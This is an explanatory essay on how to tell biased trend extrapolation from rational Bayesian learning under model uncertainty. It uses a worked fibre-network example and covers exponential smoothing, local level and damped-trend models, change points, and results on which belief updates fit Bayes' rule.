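# Telling biased trend extrapolation from rational learning under model uncertainty

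## Two explanations for the same extrapolation

Extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by continuing its past course. People extrapolate house prices, inflation and, lately, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. A forecaster who extends a recent acceleration that then fades may have been biased, reading too much into a few data points, or may have reasoned faultlessly from a view of the world that turned out to be wrong. Observers tend to blame bias. Economists have argued since the 1970s about how to tell the two cases apart, mostly over forecasts of inflation, interest rates and growth.

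Suppose a regional fibre network has the following number of homes, in thousands, over nine successive years: 100, 104, 104, 106, 110, 110, 114, 118, 122. It adds an average of 2 thousand homes a year in the first five years of growth, though unevenly (4, 0, 2, 4, 0), and 4 thousand in each of the last three. A forecaster now predicts 125.6 thousand for next year, close to the 126 thousand expected at the faster pace and well above the 124 thousand expected at the earlier pace.

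In this example, the trend is the number of homes the network adds in an ordinary year, and the noise is the rest of a year's additions, which carries no information about the next year's. The forecaster may have mistaken noise for trend. Three good years are a small sample, the network had already added 4 thousand homes in two of the earlier years, and a dry spell with few working days lost to rain could explain the run. Or the company may have hired a second installation crew. Growth rates do sometimes shift, and anyone who knows this ought to raise the forecast after three such years.

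The same puzzle arises in real data. US productivity growth slowed in the 1970s and picked up in the 1990s, and Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, found that such shifts were hard to distinguish from temporary fluctuations at the time. Economists' long-run forecasts in those decades roughly matched a simple updating rule based on the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a trend from noisy data. That match is compatible with sensible learning, but a habit of adjusting slowly could also produce it.

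### The example in numbers

A prior is the probability that a forecaster gives to a hypothesis before seeing the data. Under Bayes' rule, the forecaster should multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, about the scatter of the first five years, and the trend either stayed at 2 or moved to 4 just before the last three years. A year with 4 thousand additions is then exp(0.5), or about 1.65, times as likely with the shift as without it. Three such years multiply the odds of a shift by exp(1.5), or about 4.5.

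Ada has watched many networks expand, and she had put the chance of a shift at 50%. Her odds rise from 1:1 to 4.5:1, a probability of 82%. She expects 0.82 × 4 + 0.18 × 2 = 3.6 thousand additions and forecasts 125.6. Ben thinks shifts are rare and had given this one a 10% chance. By Bayes' rule, his probability should rise to 33% and his forecast should be 124.7. But he gives the recent run too much weight, becomes 82% sure of a shift, and also forecasts 125.6.

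The updating rule in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) can measure how much Ben overreacts. Under this rule, the new belief is 1 − γ times the old belief plus γ times the belief that Bayes' rule prescribes. A forecaster follows Bayes' rule if γ is 1, underreacts if it is below 1, and overreacts if it is above 1. Ben moved from 10% to 82% when Bayes' rule prescribed 33%, so his γ is about 3.1. Cleo, who starts at even odds like Ada but moves only to 60%, has a γ of about 0.3.

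| | Chance of a shift, beforehand | Chance afterwards by Bayes' rule | Chance the forecaster settles on | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 50% | 82% | 82% | 125.6 |
| Ben | 10% | 33% | 82% | 125.6 |
| Cleo | 50% | 82% | 60% | 125.2 |

Cleo underreacts, yet her forecast is higher than the one Ben should have made. Overreaction and underreaction here mean revising a forecast by more or less than the person's own prior and model justify. Extrapolation bias likewise means giving recent observations more or less weight than the forecaster's own information and model justify. The justified weight depends on how often lasting changes occur relative to the noise, and time-series theory has a formula for it.

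An outsider who sees only the series and the forecasts cannot tell Ada from Ben. If next year's figure is 124, both miss by 1.6. The two explanations are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict the same observable data, but this holds only for a given body of data. If the outsider had asked Ada and Ben three years earlier how likely a shift was, their answers would have differed. Without such answers, the outsider has to rely on their own opinions, and one who is convinced that shifts are rare will mistake Ada for Ben. *The Perils of Overreaction* (2024), which compares ways people depart from Bayes' rule, observes that a belief may look malformed because the person started from a prior the observer thinks is wrong.

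All three forecasters face model uncertainty, since they consider more than one account of how the series arises and do not know which is right. They may also have a misspecified model, meaning that none of the accounts they consider is the true process. Suppose that the new crew works part-time and the trend has really moved to 2.8. Ada is comparing only 2 and 4. As data accumulate, they will favour 2, the nearer of her two candidates, and she will become increasingly sure of it while underpredicting by an average of 0.8 thousand homes a year. She still applies Bayes' rule correctly at every step. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study people like Ada, who update correctly within a model that may exclude the truth.

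### Using information well and having it

Ada is rational by the standard of rational learning but not by that of rational expectations. Rational learning requires a forecaster to update by Bayes' rule from a stated prior over models and parameters, whether or not the true model is among them. Rational expectations, which the economist John Muth introduced in 1961, also requires the forecaster to know the process that generates the data. Friedman (1979), in *Optimal expectations and the extreme information assumptions of 'rational expectations' macromodels*, distinguished the assumption that people use their information efficiently from assumptions about what information they have.

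The second assumption is much harder to defend. DeCanio (1979), in *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience*, called the literature "strangely vague" about how anyone could come to have rational expectations. Muth had supposed that competition would favour producers who formed them. DeCanio replied that this depends on how costly and technically difficult they are to form. A textbook account, QuantEcon's *Expectations and Behavior*, divides the idea differently, into the assumptions that people do the best they can given the constraints they perceive and that these perceptions are consistent across people. One forecaster cannot guarantee that consistency by reasoning carefully.

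### What a predictable error refutes

Economists usually test forecasters by checking whether information available at the time of a forecast helps predict its error. If inflation forecasts are too low on average, or tend to remain too low after being revised upward, the forecasters apparently failed to use some of that information. Professional forecasters regularly fail such tests.

*Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) sets out the two assumptions behind these tests. The first is that forecasters aim to minimise their average squared error, so they report their expected value given their information. The second is that they know the true model, including its parameter values. A predictable error is evidence against the two together but doesn't show which one failed, a difficulty economists call the joint-hypothesis problem. Even the first assumption can fail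 when a forecaster is rational. For example, a forecaster whose employer punishes overprediction more than underprediction has good reason to lower every forecast.

Farmer and colleagues showed how much the second assumption matters by simulating interest rates, so that they knew the truth. They gave Bayesian forecasters the correct type of model but uncertain parameters, and varied the forecasters' starting belief about persistence, the share of a deviation from the long-run mean that remains one period later. When that belief was centred on too little persistence, the forecasters' errors had the pattern that economists read as underreaction. Too much persistence gave the pattern of overreaction, and a belief centred on the true values gave no pattern. Every forecaster followed Bayes' rule exactly. After 70 simulated years of learning, they were still far from the truth, because quarterly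 movements in interest rates carry little information about where rates settle in the long run.

The same paper states the limits of this defence of forecasters. A Bayesian learns the parameters fast when fluctuations die out quickly and keep a steady size, or when a pattern repeats often, as the seasons do. If forecasters made the same mistake about such a series for decades, it would be much harder to excuse.

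Errors can look predictable even when both assumptions hold. A forecaster might know that the fibre network's trend is always either 2 or 4, which of the two it is now, and that it has a 10% chance of switching each year. While the trend is 4, the correct forecast is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8. Until the trend switches, additions average 4, so the forecasts are too low by an average of 0.2 a year. Someone who later studies only those years will find a steady bias. In Hajdini and Kurmann's *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts* (2022), such switches produce waves of apparent overreaction and underreaction as the sample window moves. In a later version of the paper, Hajdini and Kurmann conclude that predictable errors alone are not enough to reject rational expectations, and they propose a test that allows for the switches.

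### Clinging to the old trend

Giving the latest numbers too little weight is as serious a mistake as giving them too much. If the second crew is real, a forecaster who keeps adding 2 thousand homes to the latest count will fall short by 2 thousand, on average, every year. People rarely call this kind of caution "bias", perhaps because a forecast that continues a long average looks sober.

In the laboratory experiments of *Demand Forecasting Behavior* (Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen, 2011), participants made forecasts from time series for which the researchers knew the best possible forecast. They overreacted to their forecast errors in relatively stable environments and underreacted in relatively unstable ones. Earlier experiments in *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) had suggested that this happens because people respond mainly to the signal in front of them and only secondarily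 to the kind of system that produced it. Someone who does this will react to noise in a stable series and miss a real change in an unstable one. Knowing that a forecaster is biased is therefore not enough to determine whether to correct for overreaction or underreaction.

### Why the diagnosis matters

The two forecasts call for different corrections. If Ben overreacts by about the same factor every time, a colleague who knows his prior and his habit can undo the overreaction and bring his 125.6 down to 124.7. Ada's forecast doesn't need this adjustment. If something is wrong with it, the fault lies in the hypotheses she considered or the odds she started with, and she can fix it by adding a hypothesis, such as a part-time crew, or by getting better data, for instance by telephoning the company. Adjusting her forecast the way the colleague adjusts Ben's does harm. If the trend really has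 moved to 4, the adjustment raises her expected miss from 0.4 to 1.3.

Something similar happens with real forecasts. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, tested whether forecasts would have been more accurate if they had been corrected in real time, using only past data, for biases that earlier researchers had reported in surveys of forecasters. For most macroeconomic variables, the corrections would have made the forecasts less accurate. Correcting for underreaction, which pushes each revision further in the same direction, would have raised the squared errors of average forecasts by about 12% for real GDP growth and 25% for unemployment. This correction did especially badly in the pandemic recession of 2020. Forecasters cut their growth forecasts, the correction cut them further, and the economy then rebounded faster than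 even the original forecasts implied.

Interest rates are the exception. Adjusting forecasts of the ten-year Treasury yield by a constant estimated from past errors would have reduced squared errors by nearly 30%, because forecasters kept underestimating a decline that lasted for decades. The cause of these errors is still unclear. Eva and Winkler point out that the result is consistent with forecasters having firm priors about the long-run behaviour of rates, the explanation Farmer and colleagues favour. If slow learning was the cause, the adjustment helps only until forecasters catch up or rates stop falling.

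A correction based on past errors in inflation forecasts can quickly become outdated. In *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, Tabor reports work with Roman Frydman on US surveys from 1970 to 2021. In the 1970s, an upward revision of one percentage point was associated with underpredicting inflation by about a further 1.1 points, though the estimate is imprecise. From 1980 to 2019, the figure was 0.07, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Anyone who kept doubling revisions after the 1970s would have been correcting an error that forecasters no longer made.

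Frydman and Tabor take the change as a sign that rational people were facing shifts nobody could have foreseen. A post on the same site, *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026), adds that standard accounts of bias assume a stable world and so predict the same systematic errors in every period. That is true of a bias of fixed size, but the habit in the laboratory experiments changes direction with the stability of the series, so biased forecasters could also produce a pattern of errors that shifts from decade to decade.

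## Time-series theory: when a biased smoother and an optimal forecaster agree

Many people forecast by habit, moving their last forecast part of the way towards the latest figure. A baker who expected to sell 100 loaves and sold 110 might expect to sell 103 the next day. If he then sells 98, he might expect 101.5 the day after. Statisticians call this rule exponential smoothing. Robert Brown and Charles Holt developed it in the 1950s, largely for forecasting demand.

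The rule has one setting, the gain, which is the fraction of the latest forecast error that the forecaster adds to the estimate of the current level. The bakery's gain is 0.3:

new forecast = old forecast + gain × (latest figure − old forecast)

The old forecast already includes the earlier figures, so each new forecast is a weighted average of all past figures. With a gain of 0.3, the latest figure has a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21 and the one before that 0.147. Each figure has 70% of the weight of the next, more recent one.

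In 1956 Milton Friedman proposed that consumers forecast their income in this way, under the name "adaptive expectations". He defended the rule informally, as a plausible use of past income. In 1960, a year before his better-known paper on rational expectations, John Muth worked backwards from the rule to find a kind of series that no other rule could forecast better. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* reconstructs his answer with the Kalman filter.

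### The series that suits the rule

Muth's series has two parts, a level that wanders and noise on top of it:

y(t) = μ(t) + ε(t)
μ(t+1) = μ(t) + η(t)

Here y is the observed figure and μ is the unobserved underlying level. The noise ε affects only one period, while the change η lasts because every later level builds on it. Statisticians call this the local level model, or a random walk plus noise.

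When a figure comes in above the forecast, the forecaster can't tell how much of the surprise is noise and how much is a lasting change. The best response is to raise the forecast by the share of the surprise that lasts on average. Pollock's *The Integrated Moving-Average Model IMA(1, 1)* derives this rule. The two kinds of shock combine so that the series behaves as if a single shock hit it each period, with a fixed share of that shock lasting and the rest vanishing a period later. The rule is therefore exponential smoothing, with the lasting share as the gain. The forecast is the same for every future date because the level is as likely to drift up as down.

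"Best" here means the smallest average squared error among rules that take a weighted sum of past figures. If the shocks are normally distributed, no rule of any kind has a smaller average squared error, and the forecast equals the expected value given by Bayes' rule. Someone who smooths out of habit and someone who has solved Muth's problem can therefore make identical forecasts indefinitely.

### How much weight the latest figure deserves

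The best gain depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio, q, which is the variance of the lasting changes divided by the variance of the noise. The lecture slides by Koopman (2016), in *Local Level Model*, contain the steps. Measure variances in units of the noise variance, and let P be the forecaster's uncertainty about the level just before a new figure arrives. The gain K is the level's share of the total uncertainty about that figure:

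K = P / (P + 1)

Once the figure is in, the remaining uncertainty about the level equals K. The level then drifts before the next figure, which adds q. After enough periods the uncertainty settles down, so that P = K + q each time round. Putting this into the first equation gives K² + qK − q = 0, and therefore

K = (−q + √(q² + 4q)) / 2

| Signal-to-noise ratio q | Best gain K | Weight on the last three figures |
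|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.18 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 61% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 94% |
| 16 | 0.94 | over 99.9% |

The first row is QuantEcon's own example, in which the noise has a standard deviation of 5 and the lasting changes have a standard deviation of 1. Even though noise dominates, the optimal forecast puts almost half its weight on the last three figures. A forecaster who weights recent data heavily may therefore just be forecasting optimally.

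The formula holds once the forecaster has followed the series for a while. A forecaster who starts with no idea of the level should set the forecast equal to the first observation, which is a gain of 1. If q is 0.1, the gains for the next four observations are 0.52, 0.38, 0.33 and 0.30, and the gain eventually settles at 0.27. Anyone who judges the first few forecasts by the long-run gain will find overreaction, even though those forecasts are optimal.

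Now suppose that q is really 0.1 and that Ada and Ben, the forecasters of the fibre network, both use a gain of 0.62. When a figure comes in 10 above their forecast, each raises the next forecast by 6.2, but the best response is to raise it by 2.7. Ben knows that q is 0.1 and overweights the news anyway. Ada believes that q is 1, which would make 0.62 the right gain. By the definitions used so far, Ben has an extrapolation bias and Ada has a false belief about the process.

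How excusable Ada's belief is depends on how much data she has seen. In a long series of n observations, the standard error of an estimated gain is about √(K(2 − K)/n). With a true gain of 0.27, it is roughly 0.24 after eight observations and 0.10 after fifty, though the formula is only a rough guide for a sample as small as eight. After eight observations, a gain of 0.62 is about one and a half standard errors from the truth, and a sensible person could easily believe in it. After fifty, it is more than three and a half standard errors away. Ada could still believe in it without breaking Bayes' rule if she had started out nearly certain that q was 1, but she would then need to explain why she was so certain.

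### Errors that zigzag

When forecasters use a smoothing weight of 0.62 where 0.27 is best, forecasts that are too high tend to follow forecasts that are too low, and vice versa. Suppose that noise alone pushes one figure up by 10. Ada and Ben raise their forecasts by 6.2, but the noise vanishes, so the next figure falls short of their new forecasts by 6.2 on average.

To put a number on this, let κ be the gain that the forecaster actually uses and e(t) the forecast error, the figure minus the forecast. The forecast moves by κe(t), so

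e(t+1) = (1 − κ) e(t) + y(t+1) − y(t)

The uncorrected part of the old error carries over, and the change in the series comes on top. That change includes the disappearance of the old noise, which pulls the new error in the opposite direction. In the local level model, the changes in the series have variance q + 2 and a covariance of −1 from one period to the next, again in units of the noise variance. Working these through gives the correlation between one error and the next:

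ρ₁ = (1 − κ) − κ(2 − κ) / (q + 2κ)

When κ is the best gain, the two terms cancel and the errors are uncorrelated. For κ = 0.62 and q = 0.1, the correlation is 0.38 − 0.64, or about −0.26. If the gain is instead too low, such as 0.27 when q is 1, the correlation is about +0.43 because the forecasts consistently lag behind the level.

This formula depends only on the gain in use and the true q, so Ada and Ben both have a correlation of −0.26, even though Ada believes q is 1 and Ben knows it is 0.1. Because they submit the same forecast every period, any other statistic computed from their errors would also be the same for both. For example, regressing later errors on earlier revisions, the usual tool for forecast surveys, would give both a slope of about −0.42, which economists would read as overreaction.

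An outsider can tell from the correlation that the gain is wrong, but needs about 60 forecasts before a correlation of −0.26 is two standard errors from zero. Ada and Ben's average squared error is about 14% higher than it would be with the best gain, a difference small enough for either of them to overlook for a long time.

An outsider could learn more by asking both forecasters for ranges. Ada thinks the level moves a great deal, so she should be much less sure about the distant future than about the next period. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and both forecasters base their ranges for the next period on their past errors, which have a standard deviation of 1.25. Ten periods ahead, that figure should grow to about 2.6 for Ada but only to about 1.6 for Ben, who knows that lasting changes are small. Their central forecasts are still identical. The test is imperfect, because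 people can be bad at stating ranges for reasons unrelated to q, but it uses information that the central forecasts don't contain.

### Slopes

Forecasts of AI progress usually concern a growth rate, such as how quickly the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles. On a logarithmic scale, steady doubling is a straight line, and the forecaster has to estimate its slope as well as its current height. The local linear trend model in Koopman's slides extends the local level model by adding a slope. Each period, the level rises by the slope, and the slope itself takes a small random step.

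The matching forecasting rule is Holt's method, which has two gains, g and h. After each surprise, the forecaster adds a fraction g of the surprise to the level and a smaller fraction h to the slope. A forecast k periods ahead is the level plus k times the slope, so a surprise of size e moves it by (g + kh) × e. With g = 0.5 and h = 0.1, a surprise of 10 raises the forecast for the next period by 6 and the forecast for ten periods ahead by 15. Moving the distant forecast by more than the surprise is the best response if the slope wanders enough to justify those gains, even though it looks like overreaction.

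In the fibre network, everyone can see how many homes the network has, so only the slope is uncertain. Someone who starts with a slope estimate of 2 thousand homes a year and then sees three years of growth at 4 thousand raises the estimate to 3.2 thousand with a gain of 0.27, or to 3.9 thousand with a gain of 0.62. The forecasts for next year are 125.2 and 125.9 thousand homes, so close that one year's result would be little help in distinguishing the gains. The forecasts for ten years ahead are further apart, at 154 and 161 thousand, but the forecaster has to wait a decade to check them.

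The gap between forecasts of a quantity grows faster still when its trend is linear on a logarithmic scale. If one forecaster thinks the quantity doubles every four months and another thinks it doubles every six, the first expects it to grow 64-fold in two years and the second 16-fold.

Holt's method extends the latest slope indefinitely, which is often a poor idea. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, developed a version that damps erratic trends and tested it on 1,001 series from an earlier forecasting competition, where straight-line forecasts had often been too high or too low. Their version multiplies the slope by a number φ between 0 and 1 each period. With φ = 0.9 and a current slope of 3.9 thousand homes, the forecaster expects an increase of 3.5 thousand homes in the first year and 1.4 thousand in the tenth. This lowers the ten-year forecast from 161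 to 145 thousand.

Here φ is the persistence of the slope. Standard damping assumes that growth eventually dies out. A forecaster who instead expects the network to return to its earlier pace of 2 thousand a year should damp only the excess of 1.9 thousand, which gives a forecast of about 153 thousand.

Damping began as a practical fix. Much later, *Damped trend exponential smoothing* (McKenzie and Gardner, 2009) made the case for when it is the best method. In their model, the slope of a series changes only gradually for a while, then restarts at a new, unrelated value. If the slope carries over from one period to the next with probability φ, the best forecasts are damped. With φ = 0.9, the slope has a 10% chance of restarting each year, and runs last nine years on average.

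In McKenzie and Gardner's model, a damped forecast flattens smoothly even though growth itself need not slow gradually. The forecast is an average of futures in which the present slope continues and futures in which it has already ended, and the second group gets larger with each year ahead. A forecaster who believed in a smooth slowdown could draw exactly the same curve. McKenzie and Gardner point out that the appropriate ranges around the forecast would differ, and would need to be much wider if the slope can restart suddenly.

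A straight-line forecast may come from someone who overreacts to the recent slope or from someone who believes that slopes last (φ near 1). A heavily damped forecast may come from a timid forecaster or from one who expects frequent restarts. The record of forecasting methods helps a little in judging which beliefs are reasonable. *Why the damped trend works* recounts Robert Fildes's 2001 conclusion that the damped trend is hard to beat when a forecaster applies one method to a whole collection of series. Damping is therefore a sensible starting point for a series about which one knows nothing else.

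The average benefit of damping is a weaker guide to any particular series. When Gardner and McKenzie, in *Why the damped trend works* (2011), fitted the damped-trend method to the series from a later competition, the best settings produced a true damped trend for only about 43% of them. For the rest, the best settings produced a special case, ranging from a random walk with no trend to a fixed straight line. Someone who doesn't damp a given trend may therefore well be right, even though damping works better on average.

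### Doubt about a break

In the local level model, lasting changes arrive in small steps every period. Other series stay around the same level for years and then jump, so the forecaster has to decide whether a jump has happened. Statisticians call the date of such a jump a change point. Research in finance has directly compared how biased and rational forecasters handle this question.

*Competing Theories of Financial Anomalies* (Brav and Heaton, 2002) compares two explanations for why share prices seem to depart from what rational expectations would imply. Rational expectations assumes that investors know how the economy works and handle information well. Behavioural theories drop only the assumption that investors handle information well, while the alternative, which Brav and Heaton call rational structural uncertainty, drops only the assumption that they know how the economy works.

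Brav and Heaton turn the theories into competing ways of estimating a value from past data. An investor who relies on the representativeness heuristic treats a small sample as if it resembled the whole, and so puts too much weight on recent figures. An investor prone to conservatism revises beliefs too little, and so puts too much weight on old figures. The Bayesian investor doesn't know whether the value has changed, so works out how probable a change is at each possible date, given the data, and weights the past accordingly. If a change ten periods ago looks likely, this investor gives little weight to earlier figures. Brav and Heaton then compare the estimates on simulated 40-period histories, some in which the value changes and some in which it doesn't.

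A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the estimates become similar. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and everyone knows that any break came after period 30. Before seeing the data, the Bayesian investor gives a break a 50% probability and assumes its size would be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In both histories the first 30 figures average 10. In the first history no break occurs, but by luck the last ten figures average 10.4. In the second, the underlying value moves to 11 and the last ten figures average 11.

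| Estimate after 40 periods | No break, true value 10 | Break, true value 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Last ten figures only (extreme representativeness) | 10.40 | 11.00 |
| All 40 figures equally (extreme conservatism) | 10.10 | 10.25 |
| Bayesian unsure about a break | 10.20 | 10.85 |

The Bayesian investor follows the same procedure in two cases but seems to overreact in one and underreact in the other. In the first case, someone who knew that no break had occurred would use all 40 figures and get 10.10. The investor gets 10.20, which is twice as far from the old average of 10, and so seems to overreact. In the second case, someone who knew that the break had occurred, but had no prior view of its size, would use the last ten figures and get 11. The investor gets only 10.85 and so seems to underreact.

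When a Bayesian investor is unsure whether a break has occurred, the investor's estimate lies between the estimates for a break and for no break. In the first history, the investor assigns a 37% probability to a break that never happened, which raises the estimate. In the second, a break did happen, but the investor still assigns a 10% probability to no break, which lowers the estimate. A later observer knows whether the break happened and counts all the weight on the other case as a mistake.

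Ada's forecast for the fibre network has the same structure. She was 82% sure of a shift and expected about 3.6 thousand additions, which is 0.4 thousand too low if the trend has moved and 1.6 thousand too high if it hasn't. Across many networks with the same history, and with shifts as common as she thinks, the small shortfalls in 82% of cases exactly offset the large excesses in the other 18%. An outsider who observes one network sees only one of these errors, and either one looks like bias.

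The apparent underreaction is largest just after a break. Suppose the value moves to 11 after 37 periods, the break date is again known, and the last three figures average 11. The Bayesian estimate is then 10.47, less than halfway to 11, because three figures are weak evidence. Seven more such figures would close most of the remaining gap.

The Bayesian investor closed half the gap between the old average and the recent one in the first history, and 85% of it in the second, where the gap was larger. A change-point learner responds this way because a larger gap is better evidence of a break, whereas a smoother with a fixed gain closes the same fraction of any gap. An outsider with enough forecasts could look for this difference, but finding it would not rule out bias, because Ben's beliefs about the network also respond more strongly to stronger evidence and still move too far.

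Investors may also be slow because they rule out breaks. In Qiu's (2026) *Mislearning of Factor Risk Premia under Structural Breaks*, investors estimate the average reward for holding certain kinds of shares. They follow the Kalman filter exactly but assume that this reward drifts slowly and never jumps. Their q is too low, so their gain is too small, and after each break their estimates stay wrong in the same direction for several periods. Qiu keeps their belief about the size of lasting changes fixed, arguing in part that people learn such variances much more slowly than the level itself.

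To find such episodes in market data, Qiu compares two models of returns, one with breaks and one without, and measures how much more probable each new return was under the model with breaks. A high ratio is good evidence that a stable model fits badly at that moment. Qiu assumes that investors believed the stable model, but has no record of their beliefs. Investors who knew about breaks but kept their old estimates would also have been slow to adjust.

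Brav and Heaton find the two theories hard to distinguish because, although they begin from opposite assumptions, their estimators look very similar and predict similar prices. Traders face the same difficulty. Even if irrational investors have caused an odd pattern in prices, it can persist until those who would profit by betting against it convince themselves, and the people whose money they manage, that it has no rational explanation.

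### Watching one forecaster on several series

Their pessimism is justified for a single series of prices or forecasts. With several series, an outsider can try to tell Ada and Ben apart because the best gain changes with q. Suppose they move to a series with q = 0.04, of which both have a long record. Ada should learn from the record and lower her gain towards 0.18, while Ben will keep using 0.62 if it is a fixed habit. On a series with q = 16, Ada should raise her gain to 0.94, and Ben's habit will make him adjust his forecasts too slowly.

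Break rates work the same way. Three good years justify Ben's 33% if 10% of such networks change their pace, and Ada's 82% if half do. Someone who is 82% sure in both cases is ignoring the break rate, and a peculiar prior about one network can't explain that.

Researchers can set q in the laboratory, as Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen did. The replication by Katok and Hyndman (2023), *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"*, uses an equivalent version of the gain formula. In the original study, participants' average gain was 0.39 where the best gain was 0, and 0.70 where it was 0.94, so they adapted to the series, but too little.

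Too little adaptation does not by itself prove bias, because a rational forecaster may be unable to tell the series apart. Suppose half the series have q = 0.1 and half have q = 1, and Ada starts forecasting each one with no history and no label. At first she has to treat them alike, so any compromise she chooses will be too responsive for the stable series and too slow for the unstable ones, which is the pattern that Kremer and colleagues interpret as bias. The comparison therefore requires forecasters who know each q or have seen enough of each series to estimate it.

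Outside the laboratory, the signal-to-noise ratio q may change within a single series. Shephard (2013) extends the local level model to let q vary over time and applies it to inflation. In such a series, the best forecaster discounts old data quickly in some periods and slowly in others. An economist who judges that forecaster's whole record by one constant gain will find overreaction in the periods of fast discounting and underreaction in the others. To use the record as a test, the economist has to estimate how q moved, using only data available at the time, and check whether the forecaster's gain moved with it.

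## What Bayes' rule rules out when the forecaster's model may be wrong

An outsider often can't tell Ada from Ben by looking at their forecasts and errors. It might work better to ask them directly what they believe before and after a piece of news. If either of them changed their beliefs in a way that broke Bayes' rule, that would reveal a bias even if nobody knew the true process.

Suppose 100 people each give a 50% chance that the fibre network has permanently sped up. Each telephones a different contractor, and all 100 raise their estimate to 80%. They may all have updated correctly, although the shift looks like bias because nobody became less sure. Suppose each person had thought an encouraging answer and a discouraging one equally likely, and would have moved to 80% after the first or 20% after the second. Those two estimates average 50%, as Bayes' rule requires. In that case, all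 100 heard the encouraging answer and updated correctly on it, but their expectations about what contractors say were badly wrong.

### A condition that almost any change of belief meets

*The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi 2021) works out which changes of belief an outsider can explain in this way. The outsider has unusually good data. A large group of people share one prior, and each receives an independent signal (a piece of news). The outsider sees everyone's posterior, the belief they hold afterwards, but not which signals they expected. The group counts as Bayesian if Bayes' rule would produce these posteriors under some set of expectations that gives a positive probability to every signal that really occurs.

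Write μ₀(E) for the prior probability of an event E, and μ̄(E) for its average posterior probability across the group. The beliefs fit Bayes' rule if and only if there is a single number c such that

μ̄(E) ≤ c × μ₀(E) for every event E.

The average posterior is then uniformly absolutely continuous with respect to the prior, which means there is a limit to how many times more probable any event can become on average.

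Bayes' rule limits how much a signal can raise the probability of an event E. Suppose a forecaster gave the signal a prior probability of w. After the signal, the probability of E is the prior probability of E and the signal together, divided by w. That joint probability can't exceed μ₀(E), the prior probability of E, so the new probability of E can't exceed μ₀(E)/w.

Molavi proves the other direction by inventing a signal that never comes. The forecasters expect the real signals with a total probability of 1/c, and the missing signal the rest of the time. The missing signal would have led them to the belief

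(c × prior − average posterior) / (c − 1).

For the 100 callers, setting c to 2 gives the missing signal a probability of one half and a posterior of 2 × 50% − 80% = 20%. The smallest value of c that works is 1.6, which gives the missing signal a probability of 37.5% and a posterior of zero. So if the callers are Bayesian, each of them gave at least a 37.5% chance to news that nobody received.

With finitely many states of the world, the condition only forbids people from giving a positive probability to something they had considered impossible. If the prior gives every state a positive probability, the condition forbids nothing. In Molavi's example, a quarter of the group move from 50% to 80% and everyone else becomes certain, which also fits Bayes' rule. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) takes a different approach and similarly concludes that Bayes' rule places essentially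 no restrictions on how people update when the process that generates the data is unknown.

Ben's beliefs about the network can also be reconciled with Bayes' rule. He moved from 10% to 82% when the rule gave 33%, but we get 33% only if he thought the noise had a standard deviation of 2. If he thought it was 1.27, three years at 4 thousand homes would be about 41 times as probable with a shift as without one, and the rule would give 82%. An outsider who knows only his two probabilities can't tell whether he misused the evidence or thought the series was less noisy than it is.

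### Beliefs that spread out too far

*Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025), a revision of the earlier paper, states the condition differently. The prior must contain "a grain" of the average posterior, meaning that it is a mixture of the average posterior and some other distribution. For instance, the callers' prior of 50% is an equal mixture of 80% and 20%. This condition is the old inequality rearranged. The earlier "if and only if" result also required that forecasters not treat any of the real signals as disproportionately unlikely. In the revision, the grain condition is sufficient for beliefs to fit Bayes' rule, and a variant based on partitions is both necessary and sufficient.

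The revision also finds that when the unknown quantity has no upper or lower limit, Bayes' rule forbids posteriors with heavier tails than the prior. Suppose everyone's prior for next year's additions is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 thousand homes, and everyone's posterior is a bell curve with the same centre and a standard deviation of 2 thousand. The probability density rises by a factor of about 5,900 at 5 thousand homes from the centre, and by about 10¹⁶ at 10 thousand. This factor keeps growing with distance, so no value of c can bound it everywhere, and no model of the news can explain the change.

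This restriction is hard to use in practice because it depends on the far tails. A survey that collects probabilities for ten ranges has only ten states, so the restriction disappears. Such a survey can't show whether forecasters who widen their forecast ranges after a surprise are breaking Bayes' rule.

### What stricter tests assume

Other economists have proposed conditions that rule out more. Bayes plausibility, a term from Kamenica and Gentzkow, requires the average posterior to equal the prior. Shmaya and Yariv proposed a weaker condition in 2016. When there are only two possibilities, it requires the prior to lie strictly between the lowest and highest posteriors, unless nobody's belief changes. As Molavi shows, each condition tests Bayes' rule together with an assumption about what the forecaster knows. Bayes plausibility assumes that forecasters know how often each signal occurs.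 Shmaya and Yariv allow them to be wrong about the frequencies, but assume they know which signals can occur.

| Test, starting from a 50% prior | All move to 80% | Three quarters move to 80%, the rest to 20% | Half move to 80%, half to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molavi's condition | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Shmaya and Yariv's condition | Fails | Fits | Fits |
| Bayes plausibility | Fails | Fails | Fits |

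The middle column shows how a mistake about frequencies shifts the average belief. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) shows that, with two possible signals, this drift equals a signal's true frequency minus its expected frequency, multiplied by the difference between the two posteriors. Here the callers expected encouraging answers half the time and got them three quarters of the time, so the average belief rises by 0.25 × 0.6, or 15 percentage points. Either wrong expectations about frequencies or bad updating could cause such a drift, so the joint-hypothesis problem arises again.

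Passing the strictest test, Bayes plausibility, does little to show whether someone is reading noise as a trend. Suppose the contractors know nothing and choose their answers by tossing a coin. Callers whose only mistake is to treat these answers as informative might go to 80% after heads and 20% after tails. They still satisfy Bayes plausibility, because their updated beliefs average to the 50% they started with.

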